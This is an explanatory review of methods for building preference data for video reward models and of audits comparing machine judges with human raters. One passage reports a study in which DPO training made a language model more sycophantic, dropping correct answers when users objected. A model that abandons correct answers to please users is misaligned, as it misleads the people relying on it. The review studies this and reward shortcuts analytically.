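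The labels also conflict with the model's instructions. The comparison prompt tells the model to check first whether a video "faithfully and precisely reflects the caption", and only then to consider visual quality. But text match makes up 4% of OmniScore, on the simplest reading of its weights. When OmniScore ranks a sharper clip above one that matches the caption more closely, a model that follows its instructions loses the reward.

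The main published gains come from benchmarks for judging images and answers about images, so they don't show how much this matters. A direct test would replace the 2,500 VideoDPO pairs with the same number of extra human-labeled pairs and compare the two models on generated video.

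## Pairs whose label follows from how they were made: IsoVRM

A metric such as OmniScore labels a pair by comparing two finished clips, and it can rank them wrongly. In October 2026, Li and colleagues at the University of Washington and Meta published a method that pairs each generated clip with a version in which one property was deliberately made worse, so the better clip is known without judging the two. They trained a reward model called IsoVRM on 160,000 such pairs and compared it with VideoReward, which has the same design but was trained on human labels.

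These pairs also make it clearer what a label refers to. Two separately generated clips differ in many ways, and the label doesn't show which difference mattered. According to *Di3PO* (2026), a study of still images, such differences interfere with training and waste money spent on labeling. DenseDPO's matched clips differ in fewer ways, and Li and colleagues try to leave only one difference.

### Eight ways to make a clip worse

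The originals come from the video generator Wan2.2-T2V-A14B and last about five seconds. The last column of the table shows how often human raters agreed with the intended label.

| Change | How the losing clip is made | Labeled property | Raters agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled segments | The clip is cut into six segments, and all of them change place | Motion | 100% |
| Held frames | 8 to 12 frames are kept, each repeated until the next | Motion | 93% |
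| Regenerated motion | The generator redraws the movement between fixed frames | Motion | 100% |
| Edited prompt | One attribute in the prompt is changed or removed | Text match | 98% |
| Fewer denoising steps | 8 steps instead of 50 | Visual quality | 84% |
| Weaker generator, same first frame | Wan2.2-TI2V-5B continues from the original's first frame | Overall | 98% |
| Weaker generator | Wan2.2-TI2V-5B works from the prompt alone | Overall | 98% |
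| Weakest generator | Wan2.1-T2V-1.3B works from the prompt alone | Overall | 100% |

For five of the changes, both clips in a pair come from the same generator. Shuffling and holding frames are the most tightly controlled, because every frame of the losing clip also appears in the original. Shuffling is visible only if something in the clip moves, so Li and colleagues measured how much the pixels change between frames and used only the 23% of originals with the most change for these pairs. A clip with held frames jumps about twice a second.

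IsoVRM regenerates motion by keeping 8 or 12 frames of the original clip and having the generator fill the gaps. The scene stays the same, but the movement can drift from the original. It also edits prompts, generating the second clip from the same random seed and comparing both clips with the original prompt. If the original prompt asks for a red kite and the edited one for a blue kite, the second clip may look just as good but doesn't match the original prompt.

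The other three changes swap the generator. A smaller generator can be worse in every respect, so these pairs are labeled only for overall quality. They closely resemble the pairs in ordinary preference datasets, except that nobody looked at them to decide the winner.

### Three conditions and one human check

Li and colleagues set three conditions for a change. First, viewers must be able to see it and must prefer the original on the targeted property. Second, nothing else should change. Third, the losing clip must look like something a generator could plausibly produce, since otherwise the reward model may just learn to spot an artifact that never occurs in practice. The three generator swaps deliberately break the second condition.

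To check that viewers can see the changes, the team showed raters 45 pairs for each kind of change, in random order and with ties allowed. They also included 64 control pairs with the same clip on both sides, and the raters called every one a tie. On the other pairs, the raters agreed with the intended label in 347 of 360 cases, counting a tie as a disagreement. Seven of the 13 disagreements were on pairs where the change was fewer denoising steps. With only 45 such pairs, the true agreement rate for that change could be from about 71% to 92%.

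The check used 424 pairs, compared with VideoReward's 182,000 human-labeled triplets, and the team can make more pairs of the same kinds without repeating the check. A new generator might still need a new check. For example, 8 steps would not be a fault for a generator designed to work in very few steps.

The second condition is harder to verify, and the published test covers only regenerated motion. When raters judged the visual quality of whole clips, they preferred the original in 17 of the 20 pairs where they had a preference. When they compared matching single frames from 17 pairs instead, they never preferred the original. In a larger test with single frames from 45 clips, they called 41 pairs equal. The frames were therefore about equally good, and bad motion had lowered the raters' judgment of visual quality in the whole clips. Bad motion probably has the same effect when people label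 separate properties for a dataset like VideoReward's.

The team reports no similar test of plausibility, and two of the changes look doubtful. Shuffling six segments can create five sudden cuts, so a reward model could learn to penalize cuts without following the order of events. Held frames are exact copies, which a generator would rarely produce.

Real generators also make mistakes that are hard to create on purpose. In the RoboAlign-R1 project, Wu and colleagues list invented objects, drift from the instruction, and physically impossible contact between objects, which is why they didn't rely on deliberately damaged clips alone. IsoVRM's generator swaps may cover some of these mistakes, without anyone having chosen which ones.

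### Replacing human labels, or adding to them

The training set has 20,000 pairs for each kind of change. Li and colleagues used it to train two reward models with VideoReward's architecture and its version of the Bradley–Terry loss. IsoVRM-Q2 starts from Qwen2-VL-2B, the general vision-language model underlying VideoReward, and uses no human preference labels. IsoVRM-VR starts from the trained VideoReward model, so it learns from both human labels and the constructed pairs.

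The table shows how often each model picked the clip that people preferred, leaving out ties. VBench-2.0 here means human comparisons of clips from its four generators, not its automatic metrics.

| Test set | Pairs | VideoReward | IsoVRM-Q2 | IsoVRM-VR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VBench-2.0 | 11,029 | 56.3% | 60.1% | 63.5% |
| VideoGen-RewardBench | 20,997 | 73.2% | 71.5% | 73.3% |
| GenAI-Bench | 1,270 | 69.9% | 67.9% | 68.2% |
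| MJ-Bench-Video | 116 | 66.4% | 61.2% | 69.0% |

IsoVRM-Q2 beat VideoReward on VBench-2.0 and trailed it on the other three benchmarks. These are strong results for a model trained without human preference labels, especially on VideoGen-RewardBench, where VideoReward had trained on clips from the same generators. IsoVRM-Q2's lead on VBench-2.0 may be partly because VideoReward wasn't trained on clips from two of that benchmark's four generators and seems to score them too low.

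Adding the constructed pairs to human labels clearly helped only on VBench-2.0. IsoVRM-VR's lead on MJ-Bench-Video was three pairs out of 116. It was level with VideoReward on VideoGen-RewardBench and slightly behind on GenAI-Bench.

Training IsoVRM-Q2 without the generator swaps lowered its accuracy from 71.5% to 69.6% on VideoGen-RewardBench, from 67.9% to 66.3% on GenAI-Bench and from 61.2% to 60.7% on MJ-Bench-Video. Since chance is 50%, training on only the five changes that keep the same generator preserved at least nine-tenths of the model's advantage over guessing on each test.

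### The same eight changes in training and testing

Li and colleagues also built IsoVRBench, a benchmark of 8,000 pairs made with the same eight changes. VideoReward averages 73.3% on it, the best of the existing reward models, while the two IsoVRM models average about 96%. The benchmark uses new prompts, but both IsoVRM models had trained on 20,000 examples of each kind of change. Their scores therefore don't show whether they would notice a new kind of fault, such as a hand passing through a table. Training on seven of the changes and measuring accuracy on the eighth would be a simple way to test this.

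The models also seem to have partly learned to recognize how the losing clips were made. Both score at least 99% on six of the changes, including fewer denoising steps, where people agreed with the label only 84% of the time, so the models apparently use traces that people don't notice or don't mind. They do worst on shuffled segments (84.9% for IsoVRM-Q2 and 89.5% for IsoVRM-VR) and edited prompts (86.8% and 85.5%), which require following events or reading the prompt.

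Constructed labels also don't record how much a fault bothers people. If 84% of human labels favored the 50-step clip over the 8-step clip, a plain Bradley–Terry model would learn a score gap of about 1.7. In IsoVRM's data every label favors the 50-step clip, so training keeps widening the gap, and a barely visible fault can lower the score as much as a glaring one. A developer could limit this by mixing in human labels or by setting the target probability for each change to the rate at which human raters agreed with the label.

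Li and colleagues made a second test set with smaller differences between clips, using 16 denoising steps instead of 8. Eight of the nine existing reward models were 7.4 to 14.2 points less accurate on it. A generator in training produces several clips with the same number of steps, and the differences between them may be much smaller still.

What a reward model learns depends on how the losing examples are made. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* trained a reward model to prefer an image caption to an altered copy, for example with one color word changed. Two models trained on separate subsets of the altered captions scored about the same on a standard benchmark but differed by 6.4 points in judging whether a caption described things that weren't there. When the losing caption instead came from a different image, the model reached 99% accuracy in training but scored lower on the benchmark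 than it had before training, because it had mostly learned shortcuts such as length and style. High accuracy on constructed pairs is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned what the pairs were meant to teach.

### Generators trained with IsoVRM

The team then used each reward model to train the same generator, Wan2.2-TI2V-5B. For each prompt, the generator made eight clips, the reward model scored them, and training pushed the generator toward clips that scored above the group's average. Raters compared the three resulting generators on 80 new prompts, with three judgments per comparison.

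| Reward model used in training | Human win frequency | VBench-2.0 score | Score without multi-view consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | not compared | 47.3 | 48.3 |
| VideoReward | 43.3% | 49.0 | 49.9 |
| IsoVRM-Q2 | 55.4% | 49.8 | 48.6 |
| IsoVRM-VR | 51.2% | 51.5 | 50.4 |

A win frequency is the share of a generator's 480 appearances that it won. In direct comparisons with the VideoReward generator, people preferred the IsoVRM-Q2 generator 56.2% of the time and the IsoVRM-VR generator 57.1% of the time. Two judgments of the same comparison matched 59.4% of the time, only a little more often than chance (Fleiss's kappa was 0.18). Allowing for the repeated judgments, each preference is about one and a half to two standard errors from an even split. The raters probably liked the IsoVRM generators better, but a larger study could overturn that. They never saw the original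 generator, so the study doesn't show that any of this training improved the clips.

IsoVRM had another advantage over VideoReward in this test. Wan2.2-TI2V-5B, the generator being trained, made the losing clips for two of the eight kinds of change, or 40,000 of IsoVRM's training pairs. IsoVRM was therefore trained on this generator's faults, paired with clips from a stronger generator, and VideoReward was not. A developer could do this deliberately by making the losing clips with the generator they want to improve. But the result might not carry over to a generator whose clips weren't in IsoVRM's training data.

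The IsoVRM generators' lead in the automatic VBench-2.0 scores depends heavily on multi-view consistency, which measures whether a scene keeps its shape from different viewpoints. Both scored about 70 on it, and the VideoReward generator scored 33.4. If this dimension is left out, the IsoVRM-Q2 generator falls behind the VideoReward generator. Li and colleagues write that the IsoVRM-VR generator would also fall behind, but by their published scores it would still lead by about half a point. It falls behind only if diversity is left out as well.

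The scores also give no evidence that training on shuffled clips taught the generators to put events in the right order. On VBench-2.0's measure of motion order, the original generator scored 19.9, the IsoVRM-Q2 generator 17.7 and the IsoVRM-VR generator 13.8. Scores for plausible motion and mechanics also fell, as they did with VideoReward. Learning to generate less motion could explain this pattern, since a scene that barely changes keeps its shape easily, but VBench-2.0's 18 dimensions don't include dynamic degree, so these scores can't confirm it.

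### Learning from the gap between two weak outputs

The three generator swaps assume that the stronger generator's clip is better. That will sometimes be wrong, but research on language models suggests that this matters less than one might expect. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a model can learn from the gap in quality between two outputs even if neither is better than what it can already produce. Under this hypothesis, training the model to imitate the better output would not help and might hurt, but training it to prefer that output to the worse one can lead it to produce outputs better than either.

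Their simplest experiment used the number of bold headings in a response as a stand-in for quality. Training a small language model with DPO to prefer responses with three headings over responses with two raised its average from 5.9 headings to 81.1. Training it instead to imitate the three-heading responses lowered the average from 5.9 to 4.4, and DPO with the preference reversed lowered it to 1.1. The pairs taught the model to add headings but not when to stop, so it made almost every word a heading. The same could happen to a video generator trained on pairs that always favor smoother or sharper clips.

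A more practical experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8-billion-parameter model that averaged 57.2 over 11 benchmarks. Geng and colleagues trained it to prefer responses from a 3-billion-parameter model to those from a 1.5-billion-parameter one, using model size as the only label. The average rose to 63.4, compared with 63.0 for the standard recipe, in which GPT-4o scores responses from much larger models. GPT-4o agreed with the size-based label on 80.5% of pairs. Training on GPT-4o's choices for the same pairs gave 62.9, so changing about a fifth of the labels made little difference here.

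Across 21 pairings of models, results improved as the average gap widened to about 0.55 on a five-point scale, then leveled off. Pairing a 72-billion-parameter model with one of 32 or 14 billion made the student worse. Geng and colleagues suspect that both responses in these pairs were far beyond the student's level, so DPO was lowering the probability of good responses.

They also prove a version of the claim for a simple classifier, a model that sorts points into two classes according to a direction in space. A classifier is more accurate the closer its direction θ is to the true direction θ*. If the student learns to prefer the labels of a teacher θ_c to those of a weaker teacher θ_r, its average update points along

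θ_c/‖θ_c‖ − θ_r/‖θ_r‖.

The component of this update in the true direction is α_c − α_r, where α is the cosine of the angle between a teacher's direction and the true one. Teachers with 70% and 60% accuracy have α = 0.59 and 0.31, so this component is 0.28, even if the student is already 80% accurate. The update also includes each teacher's errors, but if those errors are random and there are many dimensions, they rarely align with the student's own errors. In this example, at least 90% of teacher pairs improve the student once there are more than 2,000 dimensions.

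Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing the Delta*, found that the idea also works for models that reason step by step. They also used a language model to measure the gap within each pair. Training on the 5,000 pairs with the widest gaps worked at least as well as training on all 16,500. Li and colleagues made a similar selection by shuffling only clips with plenty of motion, and they could extend it to the other changes.

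These experiments train text generators by DPO, so they support the method for video reward models only indirectly. IsoVRM also doesn't test the more surprising part of the hypothesis, because its winning clips come from a stronger generator (14 billion parameters) than the one trained with the finished reward model (5 billion).

### When the label follows the generator's habits

The proof assumes that teachers' errors point in random directions, but a real generator has consistent habits. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out how much a habit can reveal about the label when one model always supplies the winner and another the loser. If the stronger model shows the habit with probability p_c and the weaker one with probability p_r, someone who looks only for the habit can guess the label with accuracy

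½ + ½·|p_c − p_r|.

Suppose the stronger video generator gives 80% of its clips warm colors and the weaker one only 30%. Color alone would identify the labeled winner 75% of the time, and more pairs from the same two generators wouldn't change that.

Such habits are common in text. In pairs from two models of the Qwen3 family, the larger model's response was longer 81.66% of the time. For another pair of models, whose responses were about equally long, formatting alone predicted the winner well above chance. Training on a single pair of models also worked poorly. On average, a small student gained 4.8 points from data with many generators and a judge, but lost 0.14 points with data from single pairs. Data from nine generators without a judge beat single-pair data for three of four students, but still fell well short of the judged data.

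This conflicts with Geng and colleagues' results, though the two groups mostly trained different student models. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a released language model, found that size-based pairs and GPT-judged pairs improved different skills, and used both. A single pair of generators can therefore work, but not reliably.

A student model can also pick up a habit that no pair shows. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, studied models that drop a correct answer when the user objects. Olmo 3 did this 12% of the time before DPO and 32% after. Training on only the size-based pairs, whose preferred responses came from the larger teacher, gave a rate of 35%, and reversing their labels gave 0.6%. The larger teacher gave in 22.5 times as often as the smaller one, yet the training data contained no examples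 of a model giving in. Removing the most suspicious examples hardly helped.

In 60,000 of IsoVRM's pairs, the winner always comes from Wan2.2-T2V-A14B, so a reward model can learn to prefer that generator's habits. IsoVRM's five same-generator changes avoid much of this problem, as VideoDPO's pairs do. Removing the 60,000 pairs lowered IsoVRM-Q2's results by at most 1.9 points, but this doesn't show whether the pairs had taught the model to judge quality better or to prefer one generator's style. Li and colleagues could test this by drawing the stronger and weaker generators from a larger pool, so that the same generator wins some pairs and loses others.

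## Real footage as the preferred clip: GT-SVJ and two related methods

IsoVRM damages a generated clip and treats the original as the winner, so the quality of its winners is limited by the generator. Other methods use real footage as the winner and pair it with either a damaged copy or a clip generated from the same caption. Nobody has to compare the two clips, because people in real footage have the right number of fingers and objects fall as they should.

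A model trained this way can learn to recognize real footage, or the traces of an edit, without learning what makes a clip good, because real clips also differ from generated ones in ways unrelated to quality, such as compression and camera noise.

### GT-SVJ: turning a video generator into a judge

In *GT-SVJ*, Shekhar, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) trained a reward model first on real footage without human labels, then on a fairly small set of human ratings. Most video reward models start from a vision-language model, but theirs starts from the video generator CogVideoX, because they reasoned that a generator must already have learned how things move.

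CogVideoX's encoder compresses roughly every four frames of video into one latent frame, a grid of numbers that describes them. The judge gives each latent frame a score. To train it, the team collected 20,000 real clips from the internet and 30,000 clips from several generators, including CogVideoX.

In 30% of the training comparisons, the loser is a generated clip. In the other 70%, it is a copy of a real clip, which the team damages by changing its latent frames:

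| Damage | What changes | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Patch swap | A region of the picture trades places between two moments | 20% |
| Frame shuffle | Some latent frames change order | 18% |
| Frame drop | Some latent frames become copies of the one before | 18% |
| Noisy segment | One stretch of the clip gets random noise | 10% |
| Slice swap | Two stretches of the clip trade places | 4% |

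The team set these shares by training the judge on each kind of damage separately. The longer the judge kept learning from one kind, the more often they used it.

### What the energy measures

GT-SVJ is an energy-based model. It gives each clip x a number E(x), called its energy, and treats clips with low energy as more likely:

P(x) = e^(−E(x)) / Z

Z is the total of e^(−E) over every possible video, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. It is far too large to compute, so the training avoids it. It simply lowers the energy of real clips and raises the energy of all others, by minimizing

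mean E(real) − mean E(other) + β · [mean E(real)² + mean E(other)²].

The squared terms stop the energies from growing without limit. At the team's setting of β = 0.2, a judge that separated the two groups perfectly would give every real clip an energy of −2.5 and every other clip +2.5. The loss would then be −2.5, its minimum.

When a clip could belong to either group, the best energy is 2.5 × (1 − 2p), where p is the probability that the clip is real if both groups are equally common. The energy is therefore a rescaled estimate of the probability that the clip is real and undamaged. The loss never compares one real clip with another, so a dull, shaky home video has the same target as a beautifully filmed one.

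The formula also helps explain why learning almost stopped when Shekhar and colleagues trained the judge on only real and generated clips. The two groups were so easy to tell apart that the loss quickly reached its floor. Adding the damaged copies kept the judge learning for longer and raised its later agreement with human preferences by 2 to 3 points.

### Results, and what the human ratings add

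In the second stage, the team replaced the judge's output layers and trained it to predict human ratings of 21 attributes, using data from VisionReward. They then trained it to combine the 21 predictions into one score, using human preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry loss.

The table shows how often each model picked the clip that people preferred, leaving out ties. MonetBench is the VisionReward team's own test set.

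| Model | Human-labeled samples | GenAI-Bench | MonetBench | VideoGen-RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisionReward | 2,000,000 | 72.41% | 72.10% | 67.59% |
| VideoReward | 182,000 | 72.89% | 62.25% | 73.59% |
| GT-SVJ | 30,400 | 75.15% | 77.76% | 68.57% |
| GT-SVJ, clips of one length | 30,400 | 62.41% | 76.12% | 65.37% |
| GT-SVJ, human ratings only | 30,400 | 59.12% | 73.59% | 63.21% |

GT-SVJ came first on two of the three benchmarks, and its lead on GenAI-Bench is much larger when ties count (64.26% against 51.56% for VisionReward). These results are impressive for the amount of human data it used, though the difference from VideoReward in human data is smaller than it looks. GT-SVJ's 30,400 samples are clips, each with up to 21 ratings, while VideoReward's 182,000 are pairs made from only about 3.6 times as many clips.

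Compared with the last row, which omits the first stage, training on real footage added 16 points on GenAI-Bench, 4 on MonetBench and 5 on VideoGen-RewardBench. Much of the gain on GenAI-Bench seems to come from cutting some training clips to between two and six seconds. When every clip had the same length, the first stage added only 2 to 3 points on each benchmark.

It's harder to say what the human ratings added, because the team doesn't report how well the judge agreed with people before the second stage. Given the formula above, the judge should be good at detecting broken motion and poor at choosing between two clips with no obvious faults. It also apparently scores clips without using their prompts, since the team lists adding prompts as future work. That may partly explain why it trails VideoReward on VideoGen-RewardBench. It would also be a problem when training a generator, which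 could ignore the prompt without losing any reward.

### Discriminator-Free DPO: real clips against edited copies

The other two methods use real footage to train a generator directly by DPO. *Discriminator-Free Direct Preference Optimization for Video Diffusion* (Cheng, Dong and colleagues, 2025) pairs each real clip with an edited copy of itself. The edit can reverse the clip, shuffle a block of up to a fifth of its frames, blur it, shift its colors or add noise. Some copies combine a change to the frame order with a change to the picture.

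These methods edit existing footage mainly to save computing time. CogVideoX takes about 550 seconds to make one 720p clip on an Nvidia H100 chip, so making both clips for 10,000 ordinary pairs would take about 3,000 hours on one chip. Editing takes almost no computing time.

The team trained the 2-billion-parameter version of CogVideoX and asked 30 people to rate the results from 1 to 5. They also tested supervised fine-tuning, which trains the generator to imitate the real clips without using any less-preferred clips.

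| Training | Visual quality | Motion quality | Match to the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.12 | 2.32 | 3.92 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 2.98 | 2.92 | 3.97 |
| Discriminator-Free DPO | 3.51 | 3.93 | 4.02 |

Motion improved by far the most. The motion question covered both whether the clip was nearly static and whether the movement looked natural, so the ratings don't show which improved. There is little evidence on individual edits. In one example of a woman walking through a market, editing only the picture gave sharper frames but wrong leg movements, editing only the timing gave smoother but blurrier motion, and doing both looked best.

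Some of the labels are also doubtful. A waving flag looks much the same played backward, so training on that pair would teach the generator to avoid a good clip. Cheng and colleagues don't mention filtering out such clips, but Li and colleagues at least excluded those with little motion before shuffling.

The paper also offers a proof that its method can model human preferences. The proof shows that the Bradley–Terry formula still holds when a clip's reward is rewritten as a sum over its frames. It doesn't show that people's preferences match the edits, which is the part in doubt.

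### Reg-DPO: real clips against generated ones

Du, Gong and colleagues (2025) use generated clips as the rejected examples in *Reg-DPO*. They gave five image-to-video generators the first frame and a caption from each of 996 real clips of human activities. They paired every usable output with its real clip, which gave 4,932 pairs.

They also had people label pairs of generated clips, which makes this one of the few direct comparisons between constructed and human-labeled pairs for video. At least three annotators scored each clip on five criteria, and labeling 9,788 pairs took about ten days. Only 1,068 pairs (10.9%) had both a high-scoring winner and a clear score gap. The team kept the 3,250 pairs with the widest gaps and added closer pairs to bring the set to 4,932.

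They trained the same 14-billion-parameter generator, Wan2.1, on each set with ordinary DPO, and human evaluators compared the results on 495 test images. For video quality, the evaluators preferred the generator trained on real footage 217 times and the one trained on human labels 95 times, with 183 ties. The generator trained on real footage also beat one trained on both sets together, by 240 to 142.

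This is good evidence that real winners are useful, but it doesn't show that constructed labels are more accurate than human ones. The human-labeled set contained no real footage, so its winners were only the better of two generated clips. A fairer test would be to ask people to compare the real clips with the generated ones and count how often they choose the real one.

Pairs with such wide gaps can also make DPO unstable. The loss depends only on the difference between the generator's errors on the winner and the loser. If training raises the winner's error from 1 to 2 and the loser's from 1 to 4, the loss falls even though the generator has become worse at producing the winner. In the team's tests on a larger dataset, ordinary DPO made the generator steadily worse, and its videos sometimes broke up into blurry grids.

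Reg-DPO fixes this by adding the error on the winner to the loss as a separate term, as in supervised fine-tuning. The term's weight makes the pull toward the winner always twice as strong as the push away from the loser, for errors of the same size. People preferred the resulting generator to the original by 308 to 111 on human activities and by 242 to 101 on general scenes. They also preferred it to one trained with ordinary DPO, by 262 to 129 and 169 to 99.

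Supervised fine-tuning on the real clips alone made the image-to-video generator's output less lively. Its dynamic degree fell from 52.1 to 46.9 on human activities and from 68.2 to 59.4 on general scenes. With Reg-DPO, the scores were 54.3 and 67.2. *RealDPO* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) similarly paired each real clip with three generated losers, and people ranked its results above those of supervised fine-tuning on the same footage. The generated losers therefore seem to provide a benefit beyond that of the real clips alone.

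### Learning "real" instead of "good"

Recognizing real footage is a bigger problem for a reward model than for a generator. A reward model usually compares two generated clips, whereas a generator probably improves as its clips come to look more like camera footage.

Research on detecting AI-generated video has found many irrelevant clues that separate real clips from generated ones. For example, video files store some frames whole and others as changes from their neighbors. In *Where the Real Clips Came From*, Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that counting the frames of each type separated real from generated clips almost perfectly on one benchmark (an AUC of 0.999, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). After they re-encoded every clip in the same way and equalized the lengths, the counts still gave an AUC of 0.61 to 0.63 on three of four benchmarks. These counts aren't part of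 a reward model's input, but other clues remain in the picture. Motion statistics could separate some collections of real video from one another with an AUC of up to 0.98.

Each of the three methods deals with part of this problem:

- **GT-SVJ** relies on the damaged copies, which come from real footage themselves. But the encoder computes each latent frame from the ones before it, so shuffling latent frames can produce a sequence that no actual video would give. The judge may have learned to spot this mismatch, which generated clips don't have. Turning the damaged copies back into video and encoding them again would remove this clue.
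- **Discriminator-Free DPO** uses the same footage on both sides, so being real can't identify the winner. The traces of the edits still can, and Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their edits only imperfectly resemble generators' mistakes. They add a supervised fine-tuning term to keep the generator from focusing too much on the edits.
- **Reg-DPO** matches the first frame, caption, frame rate, length and picture shape within each pair. This removes the most obvious clues but not the traces that a generator leaves in every frame.

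None of the three papers tests directly for the shortcut. GT-SVJ comes closest, with its experiment on removing the damaged copies. A simple test would be to have the judge score two collections of real video that people rate equally. A large difference in scores would mean it was recognizing the source.

*CoRe* proposes the more direct remedy of including poor real clips, such as static or shaky ones, and training the reward model to rank them below good real clips. Since both kinds are real, the model can't rank them by recognizing real footage. However, the clips described as real apparently come from VideoDPO's pairs, which contain only generated clips, and the experiments don't isolate the effect of adding the poor ones.

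Another option is to generate both clips. *RDPO* (2025) starts one clip from a noised real video and compares it with clips generated from pure noise. DenseDPO starts both clips from a noised real video. But RDPO's different starting points may just replace one clue to the preferred clip with another, as unequal noise levels seem to have done in DenseDPO's tests.

### Evidence from still images

Chen, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *When Preference Labels Fall Short*, tested the idea on image generators. They used professional photographs as the winners and made the losers by having an older model redraw the most noticeable part of each photograph. After training on 512 pairs, Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 7.33 on the reward model HPSv3, up from 5.98 before training. Ordinary DPO on 851,000 human-labeled pairs raised the score to 6.80.

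Most of that gain came from a warm-up, run before training on the pairs, that moved the generator toward real photographs and away from its own output. The warm-up alone gave 6.83, compared with 6.11 for the pairs alone. The team suggests that real photographs are too far from what the generator produces for it to learn much from the pairs without this step. Neither of the two video methods that use DPO has a separate warm-up, although their supervised fine-tuning terms may have a similar effect.

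The winners may not need to be real, either. When Chen and colleagues replaced the photographs with popular AI-generated images from the sharing site Civitai, the HPSv3 score rose to 8.67. This suggests that whether people like the winner matters more than whether it is a photograph, although HPSv3 was trained on human preferences and may favor the polished style of popular AI images. Human preferences also influenced the original 512 pairs, because the team selected them with PickScore, a reward model trained on people's choices.

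## How closely machine labels match human raters

Two teams have compared Gemini 3.1 Pro, the judge that first labeled WorldReward's pairs, with human raters. Gemini matched 52% of human votes in one test and 87.67% of human choices in the other. Much of the difference comes from how the teams chose pairs, collected human answers and counted matches, so an agreement figure is hard to interpret without those details.

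### Four audits of judges on generated video

The lower figure comes from visual puzzles, such as mazes and color mixing. In *VBVR-Pro*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had eight generators each make a clip for each of 100 puzzles, then formed every possible pair of clips for each puzzle, 2,800 pairs in all. Ten annotators rated both clips in each pair on four levels, from fully correct to complete failure. The team turned each annotator's two ratings into one of four outcomes: a win for either clip, a tie between failures, or a tie between better clips. The model judges scored each clip from 0 to 1, and the team converted these scores into the same four outcomes, treating scores within 0.05 of each other as a tie. GPT-5.5 matched 54% of the human votes and Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 52%, against a human ceiling of 77%.

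The higher figure comes from a test of Loupe, an agent that searches the web for facts and reference pictures before it writes a prompt for a video generator. In *Loupe*, Zeng, An and colleagues (2026) made 300 pairs of clips, each with one clip from the user's original prompt and one from Loupe's version. Five raters picked a winner in each pair, with no ties allowed, and the majority choice became the reference label. Gemini scored each clip separately and chose between the two only when their scores were equal.

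A third audit tests whether a clip shows what would really happen next, given a starting image and an instruction. In *WorldReasonBench*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2026) had 15 annotators score 1,432 clips from 11 generators on reasoning, consistency over time and looks, with at least two people scoring each clip from 1 to 5. The team combined the scores into one number per clip and used the differences to build 5,969 pairs, counting a pair as a tie when the numbers were less than 0.1 apart. The resulting test set, WorldRewardBench, is unrelated to the WorldReward team's similarly named benchmark.

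*Each Judge Its Own Yardstick* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 judges on only one property, physical realism. The study used 300 clips that people had rated from 1 to 5, balanced across the five ratings, with 200 for tuning and 100 for testing. With one fixed set of criteria for every judge, the judges' scores had an average rank correlation of 0.239 with the human ratings. Very roughly, this means the judges would put 60% of pairs in the same order as people, compared with 50% for guessing. Even this result relied on some human ratings, because the team used the 200 tuning clips to fit a formula that converts each judge's scores into a predicted human rating.

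Cao and colleagues then adapted the criteria to each judge. The judge listed the physics errors it noticed in its own words, and a language model grouped them into criteria. Criteria that didn't help were removed or rewritten after repeated checks against human ratings. All 16 judges improved, and the average correlation rose to 0.315. The best judge, Gemini 3 Flash in its reasoning mode, reached 0.484, which by the same rough conversion means agreeing with human raters on just under 70% of pairs. With only 100 test clips, each correlation is uncertain by about 0.1, so the average is more reliable than the ranking of individual judges.

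| Audit | Human reference | Ties | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Ten separate votes per pair | Two kinds, both counted | GPT-5.5 | 54% of votes |
| Xu and colleagues | Ten separate votes per pair | Two kinds, both counted | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% of votes |
| Zeng and colleagues | Majority of five | Not allowed | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 87.67% of pairs |
| Wu and colleagues | Average scores from two or more people | Counted | GPT-5.4 | 63.04% of pairs |
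| Wu and colleagues | Average scores from two or more people | Left out | GPT-5.4 | 71.36% of pairs |
| Cao and colleagues | Ratings from 1 to 5 | Not applicable | Average of 16 judges | 0.239 rank correlation |

### Wide gaps and close pairs

The size of the quality gap within a pair affects agreement more than anything else in these audits. In WorldReasonBench, the judge that compared clips directly matched people on 89.1% of pairs whose human scores differed by more than 1.5 points, and on 47.5% of pairs that differed by 0.5 or less. It would therefore score 85% on a test with nine wide-gap pairs for every close one, and 68% on a test with equal numbers of each.

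The judge may have done better than its 47.5% score, which looks like guessing. Wu and colleagues don't say whether the figure counts ties, and all 559 of their ties are close pairs. If the pairs with gaps up to 1.5 were spread evenly, more than a third of the close pairs would be ties. A judge that missed every tie could then score 47.5% on all the close pairs while being right on about 74% of those that had a winner.

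The human labels on close pairs are also unreliable. Reasoning counts for 40% of the combined score, so if one of a clip's two raters gave it one more point for reasoning, its total would rise by 0.2. That could change the winner of any pair with a smaller gap.

The judge's mistakes don't look entirely random. People ranked the 8-second and 12-second versions of the generator Sora 2 fifth and sixth out of 11, while the judge ranked them first and second. Wu and colleagues attribute this partly to close pairs and partly to the judge being given eight frames per clip, whatever its length. Eight frames from a longer clip show more events, which the judge seems to have treated as better reasoning.

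Loupe's pairs had much wider gaps. Raters chose Loupe's clip in 82.33% of their individual votes, so a labeler that always picked Loupe's clip would have matched the majority on at least 70% of pairs and probably on more than 82%. Gemini's 87.67% agreement may be only slightly better than this rule. Zeng and colleagues use the figure to support Gemini as an evaluator for their benchmark, which is reasonable, but it is weak evidence of how well Gemini would label two clips made from the same prompt by the same generator.

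### Ties, votes and majorities

VBVR-Pro gives judges lower scores than a majority-vote test would, because it compares each answer with every annotator's vote. Suppose six of ten annotators prefer clip A, two prefer clip B, and one votes for each of the two kinds of tie. A judge that answers "A" scores 0.6 on this pair. Loupe's test, which uses the majority vote as the reference, would count the same answer as fully correct.

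This is why the 54% has to be compared with the 77% ceiling. Xu and colleagues don't explain how they calculated the ceiling. It could be the average share of votes for the most popular outcome, which is the highest score any judge could get, or the rate at which one annotator matches the others, which would be lower.

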